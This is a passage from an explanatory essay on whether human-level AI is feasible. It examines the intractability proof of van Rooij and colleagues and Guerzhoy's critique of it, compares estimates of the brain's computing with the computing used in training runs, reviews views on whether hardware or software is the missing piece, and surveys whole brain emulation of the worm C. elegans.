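If a perfect program exists, each run has a reasonable chance of finding one that does better than a coin flip. Even if that chance were only one in a hundred, the probability that a thousand runs would all fail is about one in 23,000. If no program does better than a coin flip, the tests will show that every run failed. The tests are also quick, since a few hundred thousand new examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51 per cent of the time from one that is right half the time.

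Ingenia's method would therefore give us a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. To conclude that no such method exists, we have to assume that some problems in NP have no fast solution, even by methods that make random choices and occasionally err. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ. We need the stronger one because the procedure uses random samples and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Guerzhoy notes that specialists widely believe NP ⊄ BPP but have not proved it.

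### Are existing systems decoys?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that Ingenia might succeed when situations are very simple, but they say the time and the number of examples required become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They conclude that no company that trains a system in a few months can have solved the problem, and they call existing systems "decoys", which seem human-like in casual tests but not in careful ones. They make the same claim about systems meant to reproduce only language, perception or reasoning, because people use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. They also think it wouldn't help to build a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could quickly make the pieces and fit them together, they would have a fast way to make the whole.

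They still want cognitive scientists to use computer science to work out which theories of the mind are possible. They reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They also reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, because that would require a feasible way to make it, and nobody has proved that there is one. This last objection is correct and doesn't depend on the theorem.

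Their description of existing systems is harder to accept. They say these systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much the systems improve. But errors can be that numerous and still be rare. If each situation is described by 1,000 binary digits, a system that fails in one situation out of a billion still fails in about 2<sup>970</sup> of them.

The theorem is about how often a system succeeds, but it rules out even barely beating chance. Language models answer typed questions with sensible sentences far more often than they would by producing random letters. A defender could say that the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so success at any fixed size doesn't contradict it. But then the theorem also doesn't show how well a system can do in the situations people face, which are limited in size.

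### Whose behaviour is the proof about?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses D for two different things. His paper was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D describes what people do. In the first step of the procedure above, D is replaced by the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on these examples, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

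The full version of the proof avoids this by assuming that Ingenia's method works "regardless of the distribution", as long as a fast program could generate the examples. With that assumption, the procedure does work. But the theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. According to Guerzhoy, computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The theorem doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that are too hard to learn.

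Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories such as breeds of dog. Suppose we call the photographs situations and the categories behaviours. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. Someone could insist that the network had managed an intractable task, so he adds an example that is certainly easy, telling dark images from bright ones. An image counts as dark if its average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner only has to average the pixels and find the cut-off from some labelled images, but the same proof would imply that this is intractable too.

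He also denies that the theorem sets a minimum difficulty for the real task. Perfect data makes Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle any distribution may make it harder. Nobody has shown that Ingenia's job is easier overall.

For actual human behaviour, AI-by-Learning as defined may even be trivial. In most situations a person might do nothing, or say "I'm not sure". A program that always did one of these would usually match something a person might do, while most random behaviours would be gibberish. So a one-line program seems to achieve what the theorem is supposed to show no feasible method can. Nobody would call that program human-like, so a useful theorem would need a definition that excludes it.

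### An earlier proof about tiny networks

Hardness proofs about learning have been a poor guide to practice before. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a neural network with only three units, two of which feed into the third. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether any weights and thresholds would make this network give the right output for every example in a given set. Yet in 2012 a network with about 60 million adjustable numbers learned to classify photographs from 1.2 million ImageNet examples.

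Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns the hardest possible sets of training examples, and it requires a network of exactly three units to fit them perfectly. Engineers train on ordinary photographs, tolerate some errors and can choose a bigger network, which may be easier to train. For example, suppose the third unit should output 1 when exactly one of the other two does. Instead of searching for weights for all three units, we could train a single unit that receives the inputs and the product of every pair of them. This unit can represent the same patterns, and a standard method finds its weights in polynomial time. Blum and Rivest themselves described two networks, the second as powerful as the first and easier to train.

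Tolerating errors doesn't avoid the Ingenia theorem, because the theorem applies even to programs that barely beat chance. But it too is about the hardest examples, and real examples may be easier. Guerzhoy compares it to the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once, which is NP-complete in general but easy if each condition offers only two alternatives ("this or that"). Whether a particular list is hard therefore depends on its conditions, and a claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn likewise has to be based on the features of human behaviour.

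### What makes a pattern learnable?

Cryptographic hash functions can produce patterns that seem impossible to learn from examples. A hash function turns a text into a fixed-length string of binary digits, and changing one letter of the text changes about half of them. Suppose someone adds a secret key to each text, hashes the result, and uses the first digit of the hash as the text's label. Anyone with the key can compute a label almost instantly, but the labels look random to everyone else, and as far as anyone knows, no feasible number of examples would help them predict new labels.

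A fast program can generate these labels, just as it can label images as dark or bright, so the proof's restriction to examples that a fast program can generate doesn't exclude patterns of this kind. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij treats the restriction as significant, but Guerzhoy points out that it also allows gibberish that no person would produce.

Some patterns are easy to learn by one method and nearly impossible by another. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly picks some of the n positions in a string of 0s and 1s. Each string's label depends on whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The other player must choose a neural network and train it in the usual way, by many small adjustments that reduce its errors. When n is large, this is almost certain to fail. A guess that is wrong about even one position predicts the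 labels no better than chance, so the network's errors don't fall as it gets closer to the right positions. But a player who knew what kind of rule to expect could treat each example as an equation and solve them all together. With 100 positions, this would take slightly more than 100 examples and about a million steps.

Solving the equations works because it considers only rules of the right kind. This is an extreme form of inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Every method needs some bias. Suppose a method has seen the correct "yes" or "no" labels of seven objects and must label an eighth. Of the 256 ways to label all eight, two fit the known labels, and they disagree about the eighth object. If all 256 were equally likely, no method could do better than a coin toss on that object.

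The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning extend this reasoning. They show that every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible patterns. But we don't need a method that works on all possible patterns, and for any particular computable pattern there is a method that does well. The ImageNet network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters to every part of a photograph, so when it learned to detect an ear in one corner, it could also detect one in the others. This bias suits photographs and would be useless for hashes. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever discover the right bias for human-level AI, but he knows of no proof that this is impossible.

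### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to start from a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least some property of it that makes learning hard. Guerzhoy thinks it would be very interesting to show that human behaviour is almost as unstructured as an arbitrary distribution, but he sees no sign that it is. People's chess moves, for instance, have structure because they have to follow the rules of chess. The proof would also have to cover learners whose bias happens to suit human behaviour.

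Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, so a record of their behaviour might include the results of algorithms as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They would often need pen and paper, and learning might be much easier if the record included what they wrote down. They may also use only algorithms already published as computer code, which a learner could read.

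Learning can be impossible simply because the data leaves out essential information. For example, someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad combines each message with a random key of the same length, used only once. Without the key, no person or machine can predict the result. A program could still behave like this person by generating its own random key and encrypting messages correctly. An unlearnable part of the data would therefore be an obstacle to human-level AI only if people could do something with it that machines couldn't.

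Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the theorem's conclusion for psychologists without answering these objections. They say the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They also point out that the existing models of human abilities that researchers have analysed are either tractable but narrow or general but intractable. This is a good reason to think no one has yet explained how general thinking can be fast. It is weaker evidence about what a machine could learn, because a trained network may do something nobody has described in a model.

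Children are evidence that human behaviour is learnable. In a passage that Guerzhoy quotes, Chomsky and his co-authors contrast ChatGPT with a child, who they say acquires language from "minuscule data". Even if they are right about the contrast, the theorem was supposed to cover every possible method of learning, and if computationalism is true, a child's brain uses one of them. Defenders of the theorem could reply that children are born with the right bias and that the hard part was finding it, but in that case evolution found it.

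### How did evolution do it?

Guerzhoy argues, as described earlier, that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second possibility is less absurd than it sounds, because even if such creatures arise on only one planet in an enormous number, they will always find themselves on a planet where it happened. But his own criticism of the theorem suggests another possibility, that designing creatures for every conceivable purpose might be intractable in general while the particular case evolution faced was manageable.

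Gödel suspected that evolution as biologists describe it was too slow to produce a human body. In a 1972 letter to the logician Hao Wang, which Aaronson quotes, he called the mechanistic view of life "a prejudice of our time". He expected someone to prove that the laws of physics, starting from randomly scattered particles, were as unlikely to form a human body within geological time as the air is to separate into its component gases by chance. Either could happen given exponentially more time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer Gödel's intuition to the consensus of modern biology. He adds that even if natural selection did need exponential time, some other method might not.

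Creationists sometimes compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 from a junkyard. Aaronson replies that the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, while simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Evolution can do this by keeping partial successes. If an organism has 100 switches, and each helps a little when it is in the right position, setting them all at random would take about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts to get every one right. Changing one randomly chosen switch at a time and keeping the improvements would take about 450. But this wouldn't work if the switches helped only when all 100 were right, because there would be no partial successes to keep.

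We don't know how much of the human brain's evolution happened through small improvements. Valiant has tried to develop a theory of what can evolve in a reasonable number of generations. Aaronson thinks we are nowhere near being able to use it to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve. He is equally pessimistic about proving the theorem Gödel expected.

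Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for human conversation might exist but take exponential effort to find. If that is true of every possible search, then either evolution was extremely lucky or we can't feasibly turn the brain it found into a program. Kalai's suggestion is easier to believe if it applies only to human programmers, who can't search for as long or as widely as evolution did.

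Someone who accepts that brains are physical and that thinking is computation can still doubt that engineers will ever find the program. But they have to believe that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, or that engineers will find no practical shortcut through a search that took billions of years. Engineers can choose a goal, plan several steps ahead, and learn from an enormous record of what people have said and done, while evolution had no human behaviour to copy. No one has proved whether these advantages are enough. Van Rooij and colleagues may be right that human-level AI won't arrive in the next few decades, but their proof doesn't support that engineering forecast.

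## Is the missing piece hardware or knowing what to program?

None of the arguments considered so far has shown that human-level software is impossible. Engineers would still need a computer powerful enough to run it and the knowledge to write or train it, and they have disagreed since the 1950s about which is harder to get.

### Early estimates

In 1950, Turing wrote that the problem of building a machine that could play the imitation game well was "mainly one of programming". Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favored the lower ones, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup>, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to play the game well. He doubted that machines needed to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

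Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could write 10<sup>9</sup> digits in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and teaching it. If one child program learned badly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared this to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it.

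Storage turned out to be the easier problem. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory holds 64 times as much as Turing thought necessary. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 binary digits each, takes up 1,600 times his figure, so either his estimate was much too low or today's programs use far more storage than they need. He also compared speeds without accounting for the brain's roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons all working at the same time.

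Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem from a list that included language, abstraction and self-improvement.

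McCarthy always thought the main obstacle was not knowing what to program. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". His student Hans Moravec disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls trying to get a computer to see in stereo in the early 1970s. While McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, the laboratory's machine ran at about a million instructions a second, far too slow even for stereo vision.

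According to Moravec, AI researchers' computers stayed at about that speed until around 1990. By the mid-1990s they were a hundred times faster, and robots began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving fast over long distances. This is good evidence that slow computers had held back robot vision, though researchers' methods also improved during those years.

### How much computing does a brain do?

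Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he reasons as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.
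3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10<sup>14</sup>.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. When Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, he got 10<sup>13</sup>. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to different light levels and can anticipate where a moving object will go.

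The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a study, commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He counted floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives most weight to a method based on the signals between neurons. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections where one neuron affects another. If a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Working out when each neuron should fire adds a similar amount, and Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits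 within the same range.

This estimate assumes that a model can leave out most of a cell's chemistry as long as it sends the right signals to other cells. Carlsmith accepts that brains also use slower chemical signals and other kinds of cell, but doubts that these add much to the total. The range could still be too low. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computing than Moravec estimated, and scaling them up to a whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence because such networks may do much more arithmetic than the task requires.

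Physics suggests an upper limit on how many operations a brain can perform each second. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that either. Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second at less than 10 per cent. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, given the right software.

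All these figures are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build a new one but not whether fewer would do. McCarthy could therefore accept Carlsmith's figure and still believe that a clever enough program would need only a 1970s computer.

### A lifetime and a training run

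We can compare these estimates with the computing that companies use to train language models. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would do about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of thirty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, the largest training run it lists. A reasonable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, since Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for a model it calls similar.

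| Brain's operations a second | Total in 30 years | GPT-4's training, compared with that total | Grok 4's training, compared with that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (probably enough) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (top of his range) | 10<sup>26</sup> | A fifth as much | 5 times as much |
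| 10<sup>21</sup> (probably more than enough) | 10<sup>30</sup> | 1/50,000 as much | 1/2,000 as much |

If Carlsmith's range is right, Grok 4's training already used more arithmetic than a brain does in thirty years. Any differences between Grok 4 and a thirty-year-old would then have to come from something other than the amount of arithmetic, such as the training method, the data or the computer's memory.

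The comparison assumes that an operation in a training run achieves as much as one in a model of the brain. Current training methods may get much less out of each operation, in which case engineers need either more hardware or a better method. The comparison also ignores how evolution had already shaped a newborn's brain. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's work, but the result may be fairly compact. Moravec points out that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to list the connections of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons one by one.

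Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), also warns that memory and the speed of moving data often limit AI systems more than arithmetic does. One researcher simulating a brain didn't have enough memory to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to recompute the brain's anatomy at every step.

### Electricity, chips and money

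Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. A 20-watt brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years, roughly one sixty-thousandth as much energy. Brains show that far more efficient hardware is possible, although engineers may not be able to build anything like it soon.

At Grok 4's cost and efficiency, a training run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations would cost about a trillion dollars and use more electricity than Germany does in a year. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10<sup>30</sup> operations less than five years after Grok 4. Sustaining that growth would require either much more efficient chips or enormous amounts of power and money.

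The middle of Carlsmith's range requires far less than that. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives that capacity per month and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a month, or 45 times what a brain would do in thirty years at the top of Carlsmith's range.

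Not everyone has access to such sites. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Access to chips and power can therefore determine who builds a system, and when, even if the world as a whole has enough of both.

### Does AI need a new idea?

David Deutsch thinks the missing piece is philosophy. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he takes the universality of computation to prove that human-level AI is possible. In his view, sixty years of work had produced no progress at all because researchers had misunderstood what they were trying to build.

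Deutsch thinks people are special because they can create new explanations, such as the explanation that apples fall because space-time is curved. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks nobody derives such ideas from observations. People guess, then try to find and eliminate the faults in their guesses. In his view, programmers can't write a program that does this until they understand how a mind produces good guesses. He thinks a system that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into behaviour is an entirely different kind of thing.

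Turing had already noticed that rewards and punishments carry very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing concluded that a teacher also needs some other way to communicate with the machine, such as a language. His objection was about efficiency, whereas Deutsch thinks the whole approach is mistaken.

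Deutsch expects the missing idea to be fairly simple, because humans can create explanations and apes can't, even though their DNA differs very little. He thinks a single idea may be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". However, the small difference in DNA also fits the view that the missing piece is hardware. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few genetic changes might mostly have produced more of the same tissue. Programmers would also have to supply everything that humans and apes have in common.

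A more serious difficulty for Deutsch is that evolution produced minds that create explanations, even though it had no theory of how they do it. Engineers might also find such a program by searching. He could reply that their search would take too long, but universality doesn't support that claim.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that trying to understand the mind first usually slows AI down. He says researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never get faster. With a fixed amount of computing, the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and programs that can use more of it, through search and learning, eventually overtake those with built-in knowledge. He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

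Go is a good test of the disagreement because McCarthy had said what he thought Go programs were missing. In 2007 he called them very bad and suggested this was because they couldn't divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, as people do. According to Sutton, attempts to build in such knowledge proved irrelevant, or worse, once programmers applied search and self-play on a large enough scale. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing about five million games against itself.

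McCarthy wrote that when a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Someone who played five games of Go a day for thirty years would play about 55,000, and AlphaGo Zero played about ninety times as many. McCarthy may have been right that AlphaGo Zero's designers were missing something about how people learn Go, but the program could win without it, as Deep Blue could at chess.

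Sutton's examples depended on more than hardware. People had to invent the general methods, and Sutton accepts that modern vision systems still have a little built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Most of his examples also had a clear measure of success, such as winning the game or recognising the right word, whereas an explanation or a friendship is much harder to score. Sutton also wants systems that "can discover like we can", not ones that contain what people have already discovered. A language model trained on human writing starts with many of those discoveries, so his essay doesn't clearly support relying on larger language models.

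### Larger language models or something else?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the convolutional networks used in computer vision, thinks the AI industry is focused on the wrong kind of system. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants systems to learn "world models", which predict the results of actions and so can be used for planning. A robot with a good world model could work out, without trying it, that pulling a tablecloth will bring down the plates. Such systems would learn from video, sound and other noisy data as well as text. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build them.

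LeCun's main evidence is the gap between what AI can do with text and what it can do in the physical world. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), he said that language models have been so successful "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves in all conditions. In a talk later that year, he called language models essentially useless for signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

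This gap has several possible explanations. Companies have far more text to train on than records of robots handling objects, and a robot has to respond within a fraction of a second using whatever computer it can carry or connect to. Decades ago, Moravec struggled with computer vision because his computer was too slow, not because it lacked a world model. LeCun may be right that a different design would learn faster from video, but that design would still be software, and his proposal relies on learning and large amounts of data, as Sutton's does.

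People who favour continued scaling argue that they don't need to know exactly what is missing. A larger network trained on more data often acquires abilities that nobody programmed, as when GPT-3 learned some arithmetic from text. If the computing used in training keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow more than a hundredfold in three years, and they expect this to bring further abilities. They can also train on video and robot data, so LeCun's complaint about text doesn't necessarily apply to scaling.

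But growth in computing doesn't measure growth in ability. If each further improvement takes ten times as much computing as the last, fivefold growth a year will produce an improvement roughly every 17 months, and only while companies can afford it. There may also be abilities that no amount of the same training would produce. According to Fortune, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AI will have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own to match human intelligence, which he considers much harder than proving existing ones. His view is close to Deutsch's, although his company trains very large models.

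### What if AI does the programming?

The Dartmouth proposal listed self-improvement among the things a truly intelligent machine would probably do. In 2007, McCarthy said that an AI could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that no program was yet good enough to begin. If programs can now supply the missing know-how, it becomes harder to say whether hardware or know-how is the missing piece, because more hardware would let those programs do more programming.

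Typing speed is no longer a problem. Turing's 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits come to about 125 million characters, and a language model writing 200 characters a second would produce that many in about a week. The real difficulty, which Turing hinted at in his joke about the wastepaper basket, is that someone still has to decide what to write, find out whether it works and throw away what doesn't.

These other tasks limit how much faster research can go. If writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instant, the team works only twice as fast, because everything else takes as long as before. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs, which depend on the supply of chips. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its research. A better measure would be how long the company takes to make similar advances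 with and without AI, ideally timed by someone outside the company.

One speed-up also doesn't have to lead to another. Suppose each advance makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next advance takes twice as much work as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes 16 months and the third 21, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. If each advance instead takes only 1.2 times as much work as the last, it takes 80 per cent as long, and any number of advances would fit into five years, though in practice chips and electricity would run short first. Progress speeds up only if each advance increases the speed of research by a larger factor than the work required, and either factor could change as research goes on.

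The effect also depends on what is missing. If the problem is that training wastes computing, programs that write and test code could help a great deal, because a computer can measure whether a change reduces the computing that training needs. If LeCun is right, language models might still write much of the software for the systems that replace them, since he accepts that they can write code. But if Deutsch is right, today's systems can't create explanations, and finding the missing idea requires that ability, so people would have to find it first.

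### Can anyone test the claim that it's only engineering?

Researchers have a poor record of predicting progress in AI, and slides from a lecture by Mitchell (2022) collect several examples. In 1961, Claude Shannon confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967, Marvin Minsky thought the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. John McCarthy admitted in 2006 that AI had been "harder than we thought".

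None of these failures refutes the claim that human-level AI is possible, because that claim has no deadline. But it becomes hard to test if its supporters can explain every delay. They can do this under McCarthy's rule, by which any task that people still do better than computers is one that programmers don't understand well enough. Critics can also protect their view, by denying that a task requires intelligence once a machine has done it.

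Claims about hardware are easier to test. In the mid-1980s, Moravec predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second by 2020 or 2030. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip at about that price could perform up to 10<sup>14</sup>. Moravec's hardware forecast came true, but the hardware alone did not provide the software. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters whether anyone will use at least 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model before June 2027. That question will also have a definite answer.

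Each side could make similarly definite predictions about ability. Supporters of scaling could name a task that language models can't yet do and agree that continued failure with a hundred times more computing would count as evidence against their view. LeCun would be wrong if a language model with no separate world model learned to run an unfamiliar household. McCarthy's view about hardware would be confirmed if someone wrote a human-level program that ran on a 1970s computer, though no number of failed attempts could refute it.

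If engineers carried out many training runs of well over 10<sup>30</sup> operations, using data as rich as a child's experience, and the resulting programs still fell far short of human abilities, it would be hard to keep blaming a lack of computing power. The engineers could still say that nobody had found the right program. Each serious attempt that failed would make this explanation a little less believable, but nobody knows how many possible programs would be left to try.

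## Could we copy a brain without understanding it?

If nobody knows what program to write, engineers could try copying one that already works. In whole brain emulation, they would scan a particular brain in detail and build software that reproduces its parts and connections. This is the most direct test of the engineering view, because it requires neither Deutsch's missing idea nor a training method with the right bias. So far researchers have got furthest with worms and flies, with mixed results.

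### What engineers would have to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe roughly how it could work:

1. Preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice through a microscope.
2. Trace every neuron from slice to slice and find its synapses. This gives a wiring diagram, or connectome.
3. Work out how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs.
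4. Run all these responses together on a computer connected to a real or simulated body.

An emulation has to produce the original's behaviour through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

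Sandberg and Bostrom argue that to copy a brain, engineers would have to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but not how the parts together produce intelligence. Similarly, someone could copy a circuit board component by component without knowing what it was for. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that engineers would need some understanding of the whole brain to decide which data to collect and to test whether the copy works.

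How small the parts have to be is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, which fall into a few groups:

| Level | What the software represents | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions or the average activity of groups of neurons | The most understanding of how the brain works |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and their synapses | A complete wiring diagram and the behaviour of each synapse |
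| 5–6 | Voltages, ion channels and chemicals in different parts of each neuron | Chemical and electrical data as well as wiring |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene activity and the layout of each cell | Far more data and computing |
| 10–11 | Single molecules and their quantum interactions | Possibly more computing than anyone could ever build |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two thought a coarser level might do, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

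A simulation of a brain can leave out finer details only if they don't matter individually. Software that emulates an old games console, for example, copies what happens to the bits in the console's memory and ignores the electric currents. This works because a bit stays a 0 or a 1 despite small changes in current. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so a simulation can't leave out the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation isn't feasible if brains are like this, though a program could still follow every molecule in principle.

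### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a diagram of its wiring after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. The diagram combined parts of five worms, and according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), it left a major gap in the wiring of the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

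Forty years later, nobody has built an emulation that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but cannot learn or find its way by smell. Its programmers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other animals. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some simple responses to its surroundings.

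*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the wiring explains. The team used light to stimulate one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms and watched the other neurons for changes in calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

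Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram, estimates of which synapses excite and which inhibit, and common assumptions about timing. The simulation included indirect routes through other neurons. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more, but overall the predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other.

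One possible explanation is that the simulation used the wrong synapse strengths, or treated some synapses that excite as if they inhibited. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted both to fit their measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor, so something besides the wiring seemed to be carrying signals.

Neurons can also affect neurons they aren't connected to, by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides that drift through the fluid between cells. The worm neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues stimulated it. Three of those responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Some of these signals took less than a second, although biologists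 had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow.

The experiment has limits. The worms couldn't move, and the genetic changes that made them respond to light also made them less active than ordinary worms. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain some of the disagreement. However, the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, as we'd expect if the earlier predictions had failed for lack of data.

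### The fly

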